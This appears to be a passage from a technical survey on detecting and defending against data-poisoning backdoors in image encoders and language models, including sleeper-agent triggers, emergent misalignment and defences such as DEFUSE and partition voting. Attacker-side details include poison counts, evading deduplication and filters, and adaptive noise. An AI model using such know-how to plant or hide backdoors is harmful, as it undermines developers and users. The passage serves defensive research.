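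In the CLIP backdoor of Carlini and Terzis, pairs of ordinary pictures had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, and pairs with the attacker's patch 0.78. The squared distance between two unit-length representations is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. If every pair had the similarity given for its group, uniformity would therefore be −3.6 for ordinary pictures and −0.88 for patched ones, and the higher value is a clear sign of crowding. But if only 1% of a mixed test set has the patch, one pair in 10,000 has it on both pictures, and those pairs would raise uniformity by only about 0.001.

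Good alignment can be misleading. He and colleagues designed noise that made matched views almost identical, so an encoder that did badly on clean pictures would still have shown excellent alignment on the training pictures.

### Similarity between encoders

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, measures whether two encoders consider the same pictures similar. The tester puts the two sets of representations into tables X and Y, with one row per picture, and subtracts each column's average. Then

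CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 when the two sets differ only by a rotation and an overall scaling, and 0 when they have no linear relation. Take the four pictures of a fox and a badger by day and by night. An encoder that stores only the species and one that stores only the light have a CKA of 0. An encoder that stores both scores 0.71 with either of them. None of these encoders needs to have been attacked, so a low score isn't evidence of manipulation.

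A high score isn't evidence of safety either. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared encoders using a variant of CKA based only on each picture's nearest neighbours. Encoders with different designs and training objectives agreed substantially, while untrained versions of the same designs scored below 0.01. But the attacks considered in the paper leave an encoder's representations of ordinary pictures almost unchanged, so a manipulated encoder would still score normally on those pictures. The researchers therefore compare encoders one picture at a time and treat disagreement about a single picture as suspicious.

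### Activation directions for traits

Researchers can also look for a trait, such as a tendency to flatter, as a direction in a language model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing text). In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to show a trait and then to show its opposite. A second model discarded incoherent answers and answers that failed to show what the prompt asked for. The trait's direction is the difference between the average activations in the two sets of answers,

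v = (average with the trait) − (average with its opposite).

To test whether v matters, they added it to the activations h while the model wrote:

h + c × μ × v/‖v‖,

where μ is the typical length of h and c sets the strength. If the model's answers then show more of the trait, the direction does influence behaviour.

In OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, directions for character traits appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and the early ones could still steer the finished assistant. One of the traits was "evil", so a direction for evil is a normal result of training on web text and isn't evidence of an attack. A tester would have to show that the suspect model's activations lie further along the direction than a clean model's. The directions also change during training. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, so the tester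 should recompute them for each model.

Failing to find a direction for a trait is weak evidence that the model lacks one, because the standard extraction method depends on the model writing fluent text that shows the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes a direction that this method could not extract from a model but that the researchers recovered by taking it from a related fine-tuned model.

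Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for directions that training on bad data had changed. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as subtly harmful medical advice, also starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on bad advice and another on good advice from the same field. They split the activations into many thousands of features and computed, for each feature i,

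Δᵢ = (average activation after bad advice) − (average activation after good advice).

Subtracting the second average removes changes that any medical training would cause. The size of a feature's shift didn't correlate with how much the feature changed the model's behaviour when the researchers added it to the activations. Only 20% of the features they had picked by hand induced harmful answers. The strongest one made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

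### What activations revealed and where they failed

The clearest case of activations revealing what conversation missed comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran a model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged

δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

over those texts at each of the first five tokens. They translated δ into the words it most resembled, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what the model would write. An AI agent received the results and had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning.

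An agent given the activation results identified the broad purpose of 91% of 33 fine-tuned models, using five questions to the models. The best agent without those results identified 39%, even with 50 questions. One of the models had developed a preference for cats after being fine-tuned only on lists of numbers, and the agent with the activation results detected this without asking the model anything.

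The method stopped working when the fine-tuning data was less uniform. When models were trained on one ordinary web text for every document planting a false fact, no agent averaged better than the grade for naming the topic. Slocum and colleagues used the same ratio when they implanted their false facts. The broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. Poisoned documents usually make up at most one in a thousand documents in a pretraining corpus, so this method would probably miss them.

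*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) proposes a comparison that doesn't rely on uniform training data. The tester trains a reference model to copy the suspect model's activations on harmless prompts, then measures how far their activations differ on each new prompt. The reference model had no chance to learn the hidden behaviour, so the gap should be largest where that behaviour appears. The tester still has to include a prompt that triggers that behaviour.

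### Tracing an output to its training data

The most direct way to measure one training example's influence is to remove it, train again and compare the two models. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls this typically infeasible. In the agent experiments, Hu and colleagues took 4.5 days on 16 GPUs to pretrain their largest model, so testing 1,000 documents one at a time would take about 12 years on the same GPUs.

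Measuring influence by removing one example at a time could also give the wrong answer. In the dose series, 25 poisoned examples worked as well as 50, so removing any one of the 50 would presumably have left the success rate at 100%. Each example would then seem to have no influence, although together they caused the whole effect.

Influence functions estimate the result of removing an example without retraining. Take a model with one parameter and n training examples. Let h be the curvature of the average training loss at its lowest point, and g the slope of the removed example's loss there. Without that example, the lowest point moves by g/(nh). If the loss on the output under investigation has slope s, it changes by about

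s × g / (n × h).

Suppose n = 1,000, h = 2, g = −4 and s = −3. The parameter moves by −0.002 and the loss on the output rises by 0.006, so removing the example makes that output slightly less likely. For a real model, the slopes become lists with one number per parameter (gradients) and the curvature becomes a matrix H:

(1/n) × ∇L(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(example).

H is far too large to compute for a language model, so many methods approximate it or leave it out. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored each example by the dot product of compressed versions of the two gradients, using only the last four blocks of the network. This let them process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight GPUs.

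They tested the method on models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. They gathered harmful answers from each model and scored 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by their average similarity to those answers. The measure of success was the AUC, which here is

Pr(a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one).

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score's AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model but 0.604 for a Qwen model, where it picked the wrong example of a pair about 40% of the time. The researchers also found that gradients computed with one model don't always work for another model's answers. Retraining gave stronger evidence. When they removed the 20% of a large fine-tuning set most similar to unsafe answers, automated attacks on the retrained models' safety training succeeded up to 22% less often.

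Attribution scores are weak evidence of cause unless retraining confirms them. *f-INE* (2025) shows that scores from three common methods change noticeably when only the order of the training data changes. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

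Vetter and colleagues tested their own tracing this way. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind emergent misalignment, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The subject of the documents therefore wasn't enough to explain the effect.

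All of these tracing methods start from an output the tester already has. They suit an investigation after an incident, when the attacker's command is in the logs. A developer checking a model before release has no such output to trace unless someone has already found the trigger.

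## Defences and what each can promise

A developer who has no suspicious output to trace can still defend a model before, during or after training, or each time the finished model receives an input. Most defences make an attack harder without ruling it out, and nearly all rely on some data or model that the developer assumes is clean.

### Before training

Content hashes guard against hijacked links but not against pages that were poisoned from the start. Provenance records of who published a page and when would let a developer leave out domains that recently changed owners, but they can't show whether a page's content is honest either.

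Deduplication, the removal of copies, works against attackers who reuse the same content. In the test on LAION-400M, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures per target with copies of one picture, so keeping only one copy would have removed almost all of the poison. An attacker can respond by cropping each copy differently. Attackers who plant text already have a reason to vary it, because Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents implant a false fact better than paraphrases do.

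Filters remove text that looks bad. If a backdoor needs N documents in the corpus and the filter catches a share r of them, the attacker has to plant

N / (1 − r).

If an attack needs 250 poisoned documents in the training data, a filter that catches 90% of them raises the number the attacker must plant to 2,500, and one that catches 99% raises it to 25,000. An attacker who can post automatically could plant either number.

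How much a filter catches depends on how carefully the attacker disguises the poisoned data. In *Winter Soldier*, a quality classifier for web text rated every poisoned sample as low quality, but the researchers had not tried to disguise them. The comments that Graf and colleagues planted passed the filters nearly as often as real ones. Filtering by topic can work better when the developer knows which topic to remove, as Tice and colleagues did with text about AI, but a developer cannot write a blocklist for a topic that only the attacker knows.

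*Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested six defences that inspect fine-tuning data, and reports that its poison can survive defences of this kind. In the "basic" setting, the defender is looking for poison but doesn't know the attack. In the "oracle" setting, the defender knows the attack's exact mechanism and target. One defence compares word frequencies with those of a reference dataset, which in the oracle setting is a clean version of the poisoned one.

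### During training

*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* proposes a way to separate poisoned pictures from their false captions. Every few passes through the data, the method matches each picture with the best-fitting caption from a large, changing pool instead of its own. A fox photograph that an attacker captioned "badger" will probably get a caption about foxes, unless the model has already learned the false link. The method doesn't help encoders that train on pictures alone.

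Another defence discards the examples a model finds hardest to learn, on the theory that models learn the intended task faster than the poison. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this on 10,000 fine-tuning examples, 1% of them poisoned. Discarding the half with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about as much as random deletion would. The poison taught the model to refuse certain requests, and refusing is easier to learn than writing an answer.

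Other defences search the training data for poisoned images. PatchSearch, from *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, clusters the images, cuts out a small region that strongly affects how the encoder represents an image, and pastes it onto other images. If most of those images then move to the first image's cluster, the region is probably a trigger. The method assumes that the trigger is a visible patch.

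Huang and colleagues' 2025 detector looks instead for representations in unusually sparse regions. For example, if a picture's representation is 0.6 from its nearest neighbours, and they are typically 0.2 from theirs, the ratio is 3 and the picture is an outlier. *DEFUSE* argues that backdoors in encoders trained only on pictures don't leave this pattern.

### Redrawing a picture from its representation

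*DEFUSE* tests whether a representation still describes the picture it came from. The defender needs the suspect encoder but no knowledge of its training data or the attack. The method has three steps:

1. The defender fine-tunes the image generator Stable Diffusion XL on clean photographs, so that it draws a picture from the suspect encoder's representation instead of from a text prompt.
2. For each new picture x, the suspect encoder f produces a representation, and the generator G draws a picture from it.
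3. A public encoder, DINOv2, represents both pictures, and the defender computes the cosine similarity of

DINOv2(x) and DINOv2(G(f(x))).

If a fox photograph carries the trigger, the suspect encoder represents it as similar to badger photographs, and the generator produces an image resembling a badger. DINOv2 represents the photograph and the generated image differently, and the defender flags any photograph whose similarity to its generated image is below a threshold, 0.1 by default.

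Comparing the pictures pixel by pixel works much worse than comparing them by DINOv2 similarity, because a representation doesn't record where everything in a photograph was. On the caption-based CLIP backdoor, pixel distance ranked a triggered picture as more suspicious than a clean one 74% of the time, compared with 99.7% for DINOv2 similarity.

*DEFUSE* reports results for seven attacks as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector ranks triggered pictures above clean ones. Guessing scores about 0.5 when half of the pictures are triggered, as they seem to be in these tests. The method scored between 0.81 and 0.96. It beat the best rival by a wide margin on visible patches (0.81 against 0.52) but only narrowly on DRUPE, an attack designed to evade detectors (0.81 against 0.79). On the CLIP backdoor, it tied with the detector by Huang and colleagues at 0.96.

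Testing a detector on equal numbers of clean and triggered pictures makes it look more precise than it would be if triggers were rare. In such a test with visible patches, the method found 85% of triggered pictures, and 81% of the pictures it flagged were triggered. This implies that it also flagged 20% of the clean ones. If only 1% of the pictures had a trigger, about 4% of the pictures it flagged would be triggered.

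In a harder test, *DEFUSE* poisoned 1% of a training set and let each defence delete at most 10% of the pictures. Each table cell gives the share of the poison the defence found, then the attack success rate after filtering. BadCLIP uses adversarial noise as its trigger.

| Defence | Visible patch | CLIP backdoor | BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 51% | – / 95% | – / 89% |
| PatchSearch | 23% / 58% | 12% / 87% | 9% / 85% |
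| PatchSearch with 10,000 clean pictures | 98% / 1% | 27% / 93% | 18% / 76% |
| Huang and colleagues | 9% / 71% | 94% / 2% | 20% / 84% |
| DEFUSE | 44% / 49% | 93% / 0% | 73% / 73% |
| DEFUSE with 10,000 clean pictures | 99.8% / 0.1% | 100% / 0.1% | 99.9% / 0% |

DEFUSE uses the clean pictures to help train a second classifier that recognises poison. Without them, it found 73% of the 500 poisoned pairs in the BadCLIP attack, but the attack still succeeded 73% of the time. The 130 or so pairs it missed were enough to keep the backdoor working, so a filter that finds most of the poison may do little to stop an attack.

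The generator can also repair a picture by adding some noise and redrawing it. This cut the success rate of the CLIP backdoor from 95% to 8%, but the encoder then recognised only 22% of the triggered pictures.

An attacker who knows the defence can add more noise to a triggered picture to make the redrawn picture resemble the original more closely. This lowered the ranking score to 0.78, and adding random noise to the inputs raised it back to 0.90. An attacker who planned for the random noise might do better, but *DEFUSE* doesn't report a test of this.

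### Comparing an encoder with others

The Platonic Defense, by Chen and colleagues, compares the suspect encoder with encoders the defender trusts, which were SigLIP2 and DINOv2 in most tests. It comes from the research group behind DEFUSE and the Noisy Alignment attack, so tests by other researchers would be especially useful.

The defender trains a small network on clean pictures. Its input is one representation from the suspect encoder and one from each trusted encoder, and it learns to tell whether they all come from the same picture. The mismatched examples for training combine the suspect encoder's representation of one picture with the trusted encoders' representations of another. The network's score, called the energy E, satisfies

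−E = α × (average cosine similarity to the trusted encoders) + β,

where the network transforms the representations before comparing them, and learns α and β. A fox photograph with the trigger looks like a mismatch, because the suspect encoder places it among the badgers and the trusted encoders place it among the foxes. It therefore gets a high energy.

Chen and colleagues prove that, for the ideal energy function, the average energy of mismatched examples exceeds that of matched ones by at least the mutual information between the suspect and trusted representations. Mutual information measures how much one representation reveals about the other. If γ is the gap between the two averages and κ measures the spread of the energies around them, a threshold halfway between the averages gets at most a share

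e^(−γ²/(8κ²))

of each kind wrong. With γ = 8κ this is 0.03%, and with γ = 4κ it is 13.5%.

The theorem's guarantee covers mismatches between randomly chosen pictures, but an attacker doesn't choose at random. Someone who wants foxes classified as dogs creates a much smaller mismatch than average, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

To repair a suspect encoder, the defender trains another version of the network to remove noise from its representations, using those of trusted encoders as a guide. When a picture contains the trigger, this network moves its representation back towards what the trusted encoders indicate. Across seven attacks on an encoder trained only on pictures, the repair lowered the average attack success rate from 99.2% to 3.4% and raised accuracy on triggered pictures from 0.6% to 66.5%. Accuracy on clean pictures also rose slightly. Neither of two attacks on an image-text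 encoder succeeded after the repair. Ordinary adversarial examples, which need no poisoning, still fooled the repaired encoder 36% of the time.

The researchers then assumed that the attacker had also backdoored some of the trusted encoders. They used four trusted encoders (SigLIP2, DINOv2, AIMv2 and VLM2Vec), and the table gives the attack success rate for every combination.

| Backdoored trusted encoders | SigLIP2 is one of them | SigLIP2 is clean |
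|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| One | 26% | 0% |
| Two | 46–78% | 0–0.5% |
| Three | 68–96% | 4% |
| All four | 100% | – |

Chen and colleagues write that the defence withstands two compromised encoders if SigLIP2 is clean or if the compromised ones differ enough in design. Their results support only the first condition, because every compromised pair that included SigLIP2 broke the defence. The defender is therefore relying mostly on SigLIP2, and adding other encoders does little to reduce that reliance.

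### Training a backdoor away

A developer can also keep training a suspect model on trusted data. CleanCLIP fine-tunes an image-text encoder on clean pairs. It matches pictures with captions, and also matches two versions of each picture and two versions of each caption, so that the encoder relies less on a link between a trigger and a caption. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that further training on clean data worked quite well as a defence, but it requires the developer to do more training and obtain more clean data.

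Language models may need a lot of clean training to remove a backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' Pythia runs, each tenfold increase in clean training weakened the backdoor by about the same amount. Developers also can't tell when to stop unless they know the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points to targeted latent adversarial training as a better option. This method disturbs a model's activations to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well regardless. In the tested models, it made backdoor removal more effective without knowledge of the trigger.

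### Reconstructing a language model's trigger

Finding the trigger would let a developer test the backdoor and train against it directly. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a Microsoft scanner that relies on models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples. The scanner tries to make the model reproduce these examples, collects the strings that recur, and ranks them by how they affect the model's attention and output.

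For backdoors with one fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With 13 clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be about 20%. For a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, or backdoors in models that the attacker has trained not to respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger.

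Triggers are often less exact than their makers intended, which makes them easier to find. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger also set off harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. But further training on clean data can remove most of these clues, as it did in Pythia.

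*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* shows that a search can come close to a backdoor's trigger without finding it. When the method compared a copy of the "sleeper agent" built on Llama-2-7B with a reference model, the prompts it ranked highest were close in meaning to the trigger, but none of them set off the backdoor. It had the same partial success with a backdoor triggered by lines of Shakespeare, finding prompts that asked the model to play an archaic character. An investigator could use such prompts to narrow the search but would still have to find the trigger's exact wording.

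*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a known trigger. It split their activations into many separate features, some of which distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Removing those features didn't necessarily stop the switch, but removing certain others did. A developer who removes only the features that respond to a trigger may therefore leave the behaviour in place.

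*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers used pretraining to plant a harmless backdoor that switches it from English to French. Through most of the later layers, linear probes still classified the triggered text as English. The trigger's signal travelled in a direction that the model doesn't use to represent language, so a defence that monitors for French-like activations would miss it.

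A developer can also limit what an agent is allowed to do. If the agent has no permission to download and run programs, the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted can't do its damage, even if nobody knows it exists.

### Splitting the data and voting

The best-known provable defence limits how much any one document can affect the output. The developer divides the training data into parts that share no documents, trains a separate model on each part, and has the models vote on every answer. Each poisoned document is in only one part, so it can change only one vote, even if it gives the attacker complete control of the model trained on that part.

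Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, give the rule, which comes from earlier work on classifiers. An answer is safe against k added, removed or altered examples if

(votes for the winner) − (votes for the runner-up) ≥ 2k + 1.

The margin must exceed 2k because one poisoned document can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the margin by two. If k is 250, as in the gibberish experiments, the margin must be at least 501 votes, so the developer needs at least 501 models even if they all agree. If 70% choose the winner and 30% the runner-up, the developer needs at least 1,253.

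For a large pretraining run, this would mainly reduce quality. Suppose the corpus has 10 trillion tokens and the developer follows the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. A single model would have 500 billion parameters. Each of 501 models would get about 20 billion tokens, enough for 1 billion parameters. Running all 501 would take about as much computation as running the single model, and training them would take far less. But a vote among such small models is unlikely to match one model trained on the whole corpus. With the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model in the 2025 experiments, each voter would have only 26 million parameters.

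The proof assumes the worst case, in which one document is enough to control a model. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents weren't enough. If 250 documents were spread across five parts of the training data, the model trained on each part would see about 50, so an attacker would need roughly five times as many for the same effect. A few larger models could provide useful protection, but the developer could no longer prove it.

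Text generation complicates the vote, because changing one early word can change everything after it. Ghitu and Wicker distinguish stability, meaning that the attacker can't change the text at all, from validity, meaning that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful text. Suppose 100 models vote on the next word, with 60 votes for one word, 30 for another and 10 for the attacker's. With 15 poisoned documents, the attacker could tie the top two words and might change the output. Making the attacker's word win takes 26 poisoned documents, which moves the count to 34, 30 and 36. A developer who only needs to prevent a dangerous command can therefore get a stronger guarantee from the same votes.

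Ghitu and Wicker apply the method to post-training data, where fine-tuning many copies of one pretrained model is feasible. They certify that an attacker who modifies up to 0.5% of the dataset can't force certain tool calls, and in practical backdoor tests the attack success rate fell from 40–48% to below 6%. Each answer still requires running many models. Fine-tuning only part of the network makes this faster but weakens the guarantee. The guarantee doesn't cover pretraining, so if the shared starting model already has a backdoor, every copy inherits it and they may all vote for the attacker's answer.

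The certificate also applies to one prompt at a time, so a developer can't use it to show before release that no trigger exists. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) claims that partition methods can't be used to reason about backdoors at all. It analyses the training of a single model and suggests that future work could combine the two approaches.

### Finding something to trust

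A defender who suspects that a model or dataset has been tampered with needs something clean to compare it with. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that defences applied after training usually need access to the model's internals and a small clean dataset. Defenders without a clean dataset can use public encoders and generators instead.

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured how much a trusted encoder helps against an attack that changes only labels, for 3% of the pictures in CIFAR-10. Their check compares each picture's label with those of its nearest neighbours. When the attack targeted dogs and cats, the check ranked a wrongly labeled picture as more suspicious than a correctly labeled one 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, if it used representations from the poisoned model, which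 had been trained on the labels being checked. With DINOv2's representations, the figure was 97%. With representations from the poisoned model's architecture trained on clean labels, which a real defender wouldn't have, it was 99.5%.

A related check on DINOv2's representations picked out the most suspicious 5% to 6% of pictures. Deleting them lowered the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 0.2% for trucks labeled as deer, and from 95% to 24% for dogs labeled as cats. An attacker who knew which check the defender would use could choose labels so that the check found only 1.4% of them. Dey and Islam also warn that DINOv2 already recognises CIFAR-10 pictures very well, so their results may not carry over to medical scans or other unfamiliar subjects. *DEFUSE* is somewhat encouraging on this point because its generator, fine-tuned on ordinary photographs, also worked on medical and satellite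 images, though it flagged 17% of clean chest X-rays.

Unlabeled data comes with no labels to check. When Dey and Islam tried a defence that ignores labels and looks for an unusual cluster within a class, it worked much worse with DINOv2, because that encoder had never learned the trigger and so didn't group the poisoned pictures together. For unlabeled data, the defender can compare the trusted encoder's output with a caption, a pseudo-label or the suspect encoder's output, as the Platonic Defense does.

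Public encoders aren't independent if they learned from the same web pages. Someone who buys the expired domains behind one large dataset may poison several encoders at once, which would then agree on the wrong answer. Different training methods offer some protection. DINOv2, for instance, trained without captions, so a false caption can't affect it, though a poisoned picture could. DINOv2 is also the trusted encoder in DEFUSE, in the Platonic Defense's main tests and in the label check by Dey and Islam, so a backdoor in it would weaken all three.

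A generator is harder for an attacker to corrupt. To get past DEFUSE, an attacker would have to teach the generator to draw a fox from a representation that otherwise corresponds to badgers. A test of this attack added up to 30,000 triggered pictures, about 3% of the total, to the generator's fine-tuning data, and detection got only slightly worse. The test did not poison the generator's original training data.

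Small curated sets are the most practical reference for pictures. DEFUSE removed nearly all of the poison in its filtering tests when it had 10,000 clean pictures, a number one person could check in about 14 hours at five seconds each. A person checking this way can spot a pasted patch or a false caption, but probably not a faint pattern such as CTRL's.

Language models have no comparable reference for pretraining. Minder, Dumas and colleagues could compare a fine-tuned model with its earlier version, but a pretrained model has none, and training a clean model for comparison requires the clean corpus that the developer lacks. Reading 10,000 web pages to build one would take 500 hours at three minutes a page and yield only a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus. Models from other developers could serve as references, but many of them also learned from Common Crawl, so a page planted there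 may have reached them too.
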